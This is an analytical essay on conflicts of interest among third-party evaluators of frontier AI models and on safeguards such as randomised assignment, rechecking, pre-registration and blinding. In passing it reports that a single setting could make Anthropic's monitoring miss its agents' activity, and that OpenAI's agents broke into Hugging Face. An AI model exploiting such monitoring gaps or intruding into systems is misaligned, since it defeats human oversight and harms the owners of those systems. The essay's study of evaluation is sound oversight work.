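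These reviews show that METR was vigilant about Anthropic's arguments, but the hypothesis concerns vigilance about one's own judgement. In all three reviews, METR criticised how Anthropic had argued or presented its case but agreed that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, and in November METR went further than a timid reviewer would have, saying that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. But a reviewer who found it easier to fault a survey than to call a company's models dangerous could have produced the same pattern, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

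It is unclear which way a conflict of interest would have pushed METR in November. A company might not want to hear that its AI is accelerating research enough to be dangerous, but it might be happy for investors to hear that it is improving its models twice as fast. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Published criticism also doesn't show which questions nobody asked. An evaluator who reports five problems may seem thorough, but there might have been fifty to find. METR has sometimes stated what its reviews did and did not cover. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In March 2026, METR (2026) again saw an unredacted report, this time about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review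 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

METR deserves credit for its useful disclosure, but an evaluator can list only the omissions she knows about. If depending on a company for access makes some questions seem less interesting to her, she won't record them as questions she avoided.

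### What companies do with the findings

Evaluators might put up with restrictive terms because they expect companies to act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies do. It collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.

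For 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a measure such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found policy uptake by governments for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

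The 86 per cent figure measures how often the public can't see a response, so it probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company can fix a weakness quietly, or fix it without saying who found it. The definition also excludes some real effects of evaluation. For instance, METR expected Anthropic to revise its February risk report after the May review, but correcting an argument doesn't count as a safeguard.

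The study doesn't compare evaluators who depended on a company for access with those who didn't, so it can't show whether dependence softens findings. It does suggest that the lack of visible responses might matter in two opposing ways. A company that can ignore a bad finding with few consequences has less reason to punish the evaluator, which should make her freer to publish it. But if publishing achieves little, her best hope of getting a problem fixed may be to persuade the company's staff in private, so she needs them to keep talking to her. She could then soften her published findings and sincerely believe she was doing it for safety.

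## Staff ties, funders and reputation in AI evaluation

An evaluator who needs a company's staff to keep talking to her may already know some of them well. She may have worked with them, share a building with them or hope to join them, and her salary may come from donors who own part of the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped ties like these between AI companies, charities and the evaluators in the twelve-member AI Evaluator Forum. A follow-up post looked for ties that no question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal. The hypothesis's third link requires such residual conflicts to exist, and they plainly do, but it is much harder to establish whether they have changed anyone's findings.

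### Former employees and future ones

METR's founder left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A former job can bias an evaluator for or against the old employer, since people often still have friends there and sometimes hold grievances.

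Other staff have also moved from AI developers to evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who went from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI listed that person as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. This tie is awkward because a bad result might reflect poorly on the evaluator's own earlier work.

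An evaluator who hopes to get a job at the company has a more serious conflict, because the company can still refuse her. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but it answered "No" to the question on AEF-1's checklist about whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the assessed company or a direct competitor. That answer was true, since the evaluator was only discussing a job.

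Bak-Coleman argues that the question would also miss someone who had just resigned from the company or just finished consulting for it. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission. If METR's founder had submitted a paper about OpenAI to PNAS in May 2026, when the *Frontier Risk Report* came out, she would still have had to declare her old job.

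The criticism of the question is fair, but AEF-1 also has a broader clause requiring the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest "relevant to the evaluation". Job talks with the assessed company qualify, so an evaluator who answered every question truthfully but did not mention them would break the standard. AEF-1 therefore required METR's disclosure. The clause does not require an evaluator who has disclosed such talks to end them or leave the project. The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its later letter on embedded evaluators, which says they should mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them.

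METR offers base salaries that it calls competitive with those at top AI companies, which gives its staff less reason to leave. But those companies also pay employees in shares, which a nonprofit can't do.

### Friends, spouses and shared offices

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also said it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes the statement, appreciates its candour but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

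METR's statement describes the organisation as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the staff with close friends at Anthropic are the ones who assess Anthropic. The experiments on conflicted judges also offer little guidance, because a few minutes of small talk with a client is very different from a long friendship. Friends inside a company can also help an evaluator, because they may know which of its claims to distrust.

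A disclosure form completed when a report comes out can't include ties that arise later, and people may go on citing the report for years. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to a safety expert who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation had finished. If so, the investigator had no spouse on the board to disclose during the investigation.

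Bak-Coleman accuses AEF-1 of having "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". Andy, the invented evaluator who hopes for a job, has given his shares in the company to his sister. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. Andy would still have to disclose it under the broader clause if he thought it was relevant, but people tend to underrate their own conflicts.

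A question about friendship would be difficult to write, because nearly everyone in a field this small would have to answer yes, and the answers wouldn't distinguish a former colleague from a best friend. A question about family members who own shares would be easier to write, because an evaluator can list them.

### Money that comes by another route

METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment used most of its free tokens from Anthropic to analyse data.

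Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independence. The amount is plausible. If each of METR's roughly 35 employees used $200 worth of tokens a day, an invented figure, the total over 250 working days would be $1.75 million. The purpose of the tokens also matters. METR has to run a company's model to test it, but free tokens for METR's own engineering save it money that it would otherwise have to raise from donors.

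By contrast, SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it, so the standard evidently allows a company to pay its evaluator's costs. Readers may find such a payment easier to take into account than free tokens, even though it sounds worse, because few of them would know what a year's supply of tokens is worth.

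Donors can also have an interest in the result. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving's own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR was spun out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

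METR's ban on donations covers people who work for frontier AI companies, but not people who only own shares in them. Bak-Coleman similarly complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such a stake could be relevant enough to fall under the broader clause on conflicts, but an evaluator may not know what her donors own, in which case she can't disclose it.

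An evaluator can't slant a report in a donor's favour, even unconsciously, without some idea of what the donor would like to read. After money has passed through two organisations, she may have only a faint idea, or a wrong one, since people who fund the study of AI's dangers presumably don't want to hear only good news. Donors probably have more influence earlier, when they decide which evaluators get started and which dangers they study. Even if every evaluator were perfectly fair, the field could still neglect questions that no donor cared about.

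An evaluator funded by a competitor of the company it assesses is likely to judge that company more harshly. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman couldn't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic may no longer hold the stake, but if it does, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman is right that the standard still doesn't rule out the arrangement, because the clause on control mentions only the "system provider", which here is OpenAI.

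Two American heart associations have stricter rules about ties to competitors when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a rival drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could copy this fairly easily, since the main competitors are well known.

The best-known case of late disclosure concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should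 have negotiated harder.

FrontierMath's problems have definite answers, so Epoch's feelings about OpenAI could do little to affect the score. Critics worried more that OpenAI might have used the problems to prepare its model, which it had agreed not to do. The late disclosure kept others from judging that risk for themselves. FrontierMath is therefore mainly an example of the audience's half of the fourth link, in which readers trust a result too much because they don't know who had an interest in it.

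### What an evaluator's reputation rewards

METR is best known for a graph of the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Many people use the graph to judge how fast AI is improving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark behind it isn't good enough for that. METR has a reason to disagree, since much of its public standing comes from work like this.

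METR has nevertheless admitted that it is running out of tests that are hard enough. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but it did too well for METR to set one. METR reported this and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. An organisation mainly concerned with protecting its methods would probably have played down the failure.

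But the failure also made METR more dependent on Anthropic. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with earlier progress and probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. An evaluator that gives up a method that no longer works may have only the company's own information to rely on.

Evaluators also care about their reputation with the companies. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes a California legislator who had heard evaluators explain that they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand, and the legislator didn't say who made it or what the evaluators had left out. It also describes people who know they are holding back, so if accurate, it is evidence of a conflict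 of interest but not of overconfidence.

Alarming findings can also bring evaluators publicity. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed received national news coverage. The benchmark estimate behind it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR published both figures and said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or because its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

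"Twice as fast" makes a better headline than "40 per cent faster", so an evaluator who wanted attention would have had a reason to prefer the higher figure. So would an evaluator who had honestly weighed the evidence, much of which the public can't see, and found the higher figure more convincing. The choice at least shows that an evaluator's interests needn't favour the company. An evaluator's wish to alarm the public may partly offset a wish to be invited back by the company, but nobody can count on the two being equally strong.

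### Would stricter rules leave enough experts?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small and close-knit field, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do. METR's team for the autumn assessment was already very small. Barring everyone who used to work in the industry or has a close friend there could easily leave too few people who understand the systems.

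Experience is a good argument for letting people with past ties to AI companies take part in evaluations. Working at a company teaches an evaluator how training runs go wrong and where to look for evidence, and she can't learn this without getting to know the staff. Experience is a much weaker argument for letting her discuss a job with the company during an evaluation, since those talks teach her nothing about its safety and could wait until the report is out. It doesn't justify keeping shares. The heart associations' rule also suggests that organisations can do more than accept or exclude someone with a tie, since she could explain the evidence and leave the verdict to colleagues. On a team of two or three people, though, her colleagues may not know enough to decide without her.

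Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR must write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment. It must then consider whether publishing all of this would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than asking people whether they feel biased. METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest.

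The bias research supports this approach, because imagining an outsider pushes METR to rely less on introspection and to judge itself as it would judge someone else. But METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider, and someone whose friends nearly all work in AI safety may imagine one who finds such friendships normal.

Bak-Coleman applies the test to the oil industry. If a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the organisations that checked those companies' environmental claims, many people would trust the checks less. The comparison helps readers see a familiar arrangement from outside, but it leaves out some of METR's precautions. METR refuses money from the AI companies and their employees, and an oil company's critics would give an inspector some credit for doing the same.

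The Forum can also reply that it never promised more than a minimum. AEF-1's full title includes the word "minimum", and the letter on embedded evaluators describes its own conditions as incomplete and says "far more work will be necessary". On this view, an evaluator who meets AEF-1 has met a low standard and hasn't shown that she is free of conflicts. That is a fair reading of the documents, but AEF-1's title also includes the word "independent", and many readers will read only the title.

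### Candour and complacency

METR has disclosed its social ties, its free tokens and one evaluator's job talks, which suggests that it doesn't consider itself above influence. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, denied that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude and described its work on them as informal pilots. METR made this correction even though being known as the auditor of the leading models would have helped its reputation. The disclosures and the correction, like METR's admissions in the *Frontier Risk Report*, count against the first link, although they don't show how much care METR's staff take in private.

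An evaluator can disclose a developer's involvement and still call its evaluation independent. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and described the evaluation as independent. A note at the top said that METR had worked unpaid, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text, and that METR had approved the final version. METR had relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had run only a few tests itself. Readers who see the note can judge for themselves how independent the evaluation was. The label may still have made METR more comfortable with a company editing its summary, but the note contains no evidence either way.

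The two staff cases show how a checklist could make evaluators complacent. It is easier to say whether someone currently works for a company than whether a tie to it might bias her, and a truthful "No" to the first question can make the second feel settled. METR evidently kept considering possible bias after answering "No", since it disclosed the job talks anyway. The case of the researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR is less reassuring. Bak-Coleman notes that the AEF-1 checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* doesn't mention this recent employment, although the researcher had written about the move publicly.

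METR may have considered the old job and decided that it didn't matter. The checklist question covered only current employment, so omitting the job broke no specific rule. But if the hypothesis is right, we would expect omissions like this one, where an organisation completes a form correctly but doesn't mention on it a tie that it must have known about. A single case can't show whether the form caused the omission, because METR might have left the job out of a report with no checklist.

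Evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, also helped write AEF-1, the standard by which they judge themselves. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of its 39 references were specific to AI, that about a third were to the authors' own work, and that it didn't appear to engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Medical journals learned to ask about past jobs and competitors after decades of trouble with industry funding, and AEF-1's authors could have borrowed those questions. They may have left them out because they were confident that AI evaluators were different, or only because a new field was writing its first standard in a hurry.

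Some evaluators are openly confident in their independence. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes its experts' public reputations as a structural safeguard and calls their independence "self-reinforcing" because those reputations are at stake. Rating agencies once relied on much the same argument. Forum AI's claim is close to the overconfidence described in the hypothesis, but the firm has commercial reasons to praise its experts, and the experts may check their work more carefully than the claim suggests.

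## Safeguards that do not rely on the evaluator's sense of neutrality

An evaluator who relies on her reputation, a code of ethics or a sincere effort to be fair still has to judge her own neutrality, which people do badly. Other safeguards change who picks her, who pays her, what she sees or who checks her work, so they can help even if she never notices a bias. The best field test of such measures was done on pollution audits in India, where researchers changed the auditors' working arrangements and had engineers repeat the measurements.

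### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year and reports its readings to the state regulator. Audit teams need recertification every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

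Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. The usual system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
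- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
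| Engineers' dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the other group. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group accounted for much of that difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

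Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the penalties. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. This is discouraging for AI evaluation, because companies and governments have publicly documented few responses to adverse findings.

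### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the reforms separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated her readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even if some readings were rechecked.

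Two non-experimental findings give clues about individual parts of the reform. Auditors in the reformed system reported pollution about a quarter of a standard deviation higher as soon as accuracy pay began, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors in the usual system also seemed to report more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that rechecking matters too.

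Some firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the difference wasn't due to better auditors.

Auditors became much more accurate when they were made more independent of the plants, which counts against the idea that independence does harm on balance. But they knew that an engineer might repeat their readings, so they had little chance to grow complacent. Auditors in the usual system also seem to have made up many of their figures, which is closer to deliberate favouritism than to honest bias.

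Rechecking should catch both problems, because an auditor's wrong reading will differ from the engineer's, whatever the motive. Other AI evaluators could likewise repeat a colleague's tests if the company let them, but no instrument can measure whether a model's catastrophic risk is "low".

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

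### A legal right of access

Bak-Coleman points out that rules about ownership and disclosure don't stop a company from using future access to pressure an evaluator. A legal right of access could prevent this. It would act on the hypothesis's third link, in which residual conflicts sway the verdict, by reducing the conflict itself. In the toy model it reduces *k*, so it should help even an evaluator who isn't vigilant.

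*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding what information an evaluator can get from a company. The evaluator would list the information she needs, an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions if the company objected. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms.

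American laws have not gone that far. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, but the developer will hire the auditor, and she will know that it can choose someone else the next year. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for official recognition as verifiers but doesn't require any company to use one. Adan and colleagues mention proposals for a safe harbour for researchers who test models from outside and risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. This would protect those researchers but wouldn't get them inside a company.

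Evaluators might lose some goodwill if access were compulsory. A company that gave only what the law required might show an evaluator less than Anthropic chose to show METR. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Staff would probably do this more if the company didn't want the evaluators there.

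### Letting someone else choose and pay

If a company can choose its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to act in ways that would get her chosen again. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. An administrator not governed by companies or evaluators would then select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would earn their fee by completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

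Compulsory fees already fund some oversight. American public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews of their products. Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

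Having a third party assign and pay evaluators also acts on the third link, because evaluators can no longer hope for repeat business from the company. The main drawback is that this requires institutions, many of which don't exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, so an administrator who assigned them at random might often choose an unsuitable one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, but longer assignments also give evaluators more time to make friends at the company.

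When a public fund selects and pays an evaluator, she has about as much formal independence as possible. If the hypothesis is right, she is also the most likely to become complacent. Copying Gujarat's assignment and payment rules without its rechecks would therefore leave out the part that best guards against complacency.

Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would recheck a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that attracted credible complaints. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense and could lose their official status after repeated failures. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation.

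Kalkar and colleagues also suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are simulated. An AI company could plant known flaws in a copy of its monitoring system. Evaluators who know that flaws might be planted have a reason to stay vigilant, which acts on the second link. Learning how many planted flaws they missed should correct misplaced confidence, which is part of the fourth link. But realistic flaws take time to design, and can be designed mostly by experts who are already in short supply.

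### Waiting periods and stepping aside

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and the organisation that assesses it. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. Kalkar and colleagues favour recusing an evaluator if she or someone in her immediate family holds shares in the company. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate.

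These rules act on the third link by removing particular conflicts. They also make it harder to recruit evaluators, who may not want to give up well-paid jobs for a year. A long wait might also remove a reason to work carefully, since Kempf found that rating analysts became more accurate when banks were hiring. In a large industry, requiring a wait only before joining the assessed company would avoid most of that problem. But there are only a few frontier companies, so even this narrower rule would exclude a good share of the jobs an evaluator might want.

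### Fixing the criteria in advance

An evaluator who writes down beforehand what will count as a failure can't quietly lower the standard when she sees a result she dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that before testing begins, she record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence she needs, and that she justify any later changes.

The plan could also require her to recheck the same share of passes as of failures. That would prevent the uneven checking that inflated the pass rate in the earlier invented example, even if she never noticed which results she preferred. This rule acts on the second link by requiring checks she might otherwise think unnecessary, and on the third by leaving fewer decisions that her hopes could influence.

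A drawback of planning tests in advance is that evaluators often don't know what to look for until they arrive. In its three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's systems misclassify its AI agents' activity, and most of that activity would then probably escape monitoring. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a plan written beforehand would almost certainly have missed it. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators explore, but have them report planned tests and later discoveries separately. This separation is most useful when results are reassuring, because a flaw is real however the evaluator found it.

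### Hiding whose model it is

Hiding the company's name from the graders who score a model's outputs also acts on the third link. The evidence from clinical trials is mixed, but blinding takes little enough effort to be worth trying where the work allows it. Someone has to remove names from the transcripts and mix in transcripts from comparable public models. Graders may still recognise a model by its style, but the organisers can ask them to guess the company and check how often they are right.

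### Publishing requests and refusals

Readers can't tell how much to trust a clean result if they don't know what the company withheld. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators record each request for further access, the reason for it, and its effect on the assessment. Evaluators would also report which questions they couldn't answer because information was missing. Charnock and colleagues would require the company to explain any refusal to the evaluator.

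This safeguard mainly addresses the audience's half of the fourth link, in which readers trust a verdict too much. It should also help with promises that are hard to check from outside. For example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A list of requests and refusals would show how large the shortfall was in practice.

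Publishing a list of refused requests might make companies wary of inviting evaluators, since a refusal can look suspicious even when the company has a good reason. Companies may also resist on principle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. An evaluator could also keep the list short by not asking for things she expects the company to refuse. If she writes down what she needs before negotiations begin, readers can at least compare that with what she requested.

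### Insufficient evidence as a finding

An evaluator who must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" without enough information has to guess, and a company with alarming information may benefit from withholding it. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding. This weakens the third link, because an evaluator can decline to reassure the public without accusing the company of anything. It also helps with the fourth, because readers no longer mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety.

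A verdict of "insufficient evidence" has to have consequences. If a company can release its model after that verdict exactly as it would after a pass, it still gains by withholding information. Evaluators could also misuse the verdict. An evaluator who doesn't want to call a model dangerous may sincerely decide that the evidence isn't strong enough, just as she may find reasons to doubt a failed test. She should therefore state in her plan, in advance, how much evidence would be enough for a pass or a fail.

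### How much a second evaluator adds

A second evaluator might catch what the first one missed. How often this happens depends on how good each of them is and on whether they tend to miss the same things. Suppose one evaluator misses a fault with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The probability that both miss it is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

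When *r* is 0, the chance that one evaluator misses a fault doesn't depend on whether the other misses it. Two equally good evaluators always miss the same faults when *r* is 1. In the table, each evaluator misses 20 per cent of faults.

| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

The second evaluator catches four-fifths of what the first missed if there is no correlation between them, but only two-fifths if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more evaluators of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a standard formula from survey sampling, in which *n* evaluators are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to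 more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander focus mainly on AI auditors that share components with the systems they audit, but the same arithmetic applies to people. They also cite Knight and Leveson's classic experiment on 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. One reason is that some problems are hard for everybody, so even evaluators with nothing in common will miss some of the same faults.

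AI evaluators often have much in common. Bak-Coleman found the same people at different organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and many of the groups began with the same philanthropic funding. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that evaluators and company staff often share "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators who all worry about AI agents escaping human control might all overlook a more ordinary danger. If they all depend on the same company for access, they may also be lenient about the same things.

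Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI evaluators, but it could be done with planted faults. If two evaluators each missed 20 of 100 planted faults, including 12 that both missed, the correlation would be 0.5.

A less skilled outsider can be more useful than a second expert from the same circle. Suppose each expert misses 20 per cent of faults and the outsider misses 40 per cent. If the correlation between misses is 0.5 for two experts but only 0.1 for an expert and the outsider, the two experts would both miss 12 per cent of faults, while the expert and the outsider would both miss about 10 per cent. This is a reason to include people from fields such as security auditing or accident investigation, even if they know less about frontier models.

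A second evaluator can catch errors that a conflict has caused, which addresses the third link. If the two evaluators disagree, readers learn that the verdict is uncertain, which addresses the fourth. But using two evaluators also doubles the demand for scarce staff and exposes more of a company's secrets. Each evaluator should write down her conclusions before seeing the other's, since the second may otherwise drift towards the first. Both may also check less if each counts on the other to catch mistakes.

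### Teaching evaluators about bias

Evaluators can also learn to distrust their own sense of neutrality. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) taught some participants that unconscious processes shape judgement and that introspection can't detect these processes. Unlike the other participants, they did not claim to be less susceptible to bias than their peers.

Training of this kind acts on the first link by lowering how objective people think they are. It requires almost no resources, but changing what people say about their own bias may not change their judgements.

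Telling people about a bias often fails to reduce it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe experiments in which participants took opposite sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident and tried to settle it. Reading about self-serving bias didn't bring the two sides' predictions of the judge's award any closer. But having participants list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 per cent.

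In *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. They tended to rate the study that agreed with them as better research, and came away with stronger views. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when students asked themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

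For every test that a model passes, an AI evaluator could ask whether she would have accepted the same scoring script if it had failed the model. This acts on the second link by giving her something specific to check, which she can do even if she doesn't feel biased. Her organisation could require a written answer for each important finding, so that a colleague can see whether she took the question seriously.

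Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to think of many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. The participants apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. Asking an evaluator for one or two good objections may therefore work better than requiring a long list.

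There is some evidence that training against bias carries over to realistic decisions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Students trained before an unannounced business case were less likely to choose the inferior option it made tempting. But those students had no stake in the answer, and it isn't clear that the training would work as well on an evaluator who wants a company to invite her back.
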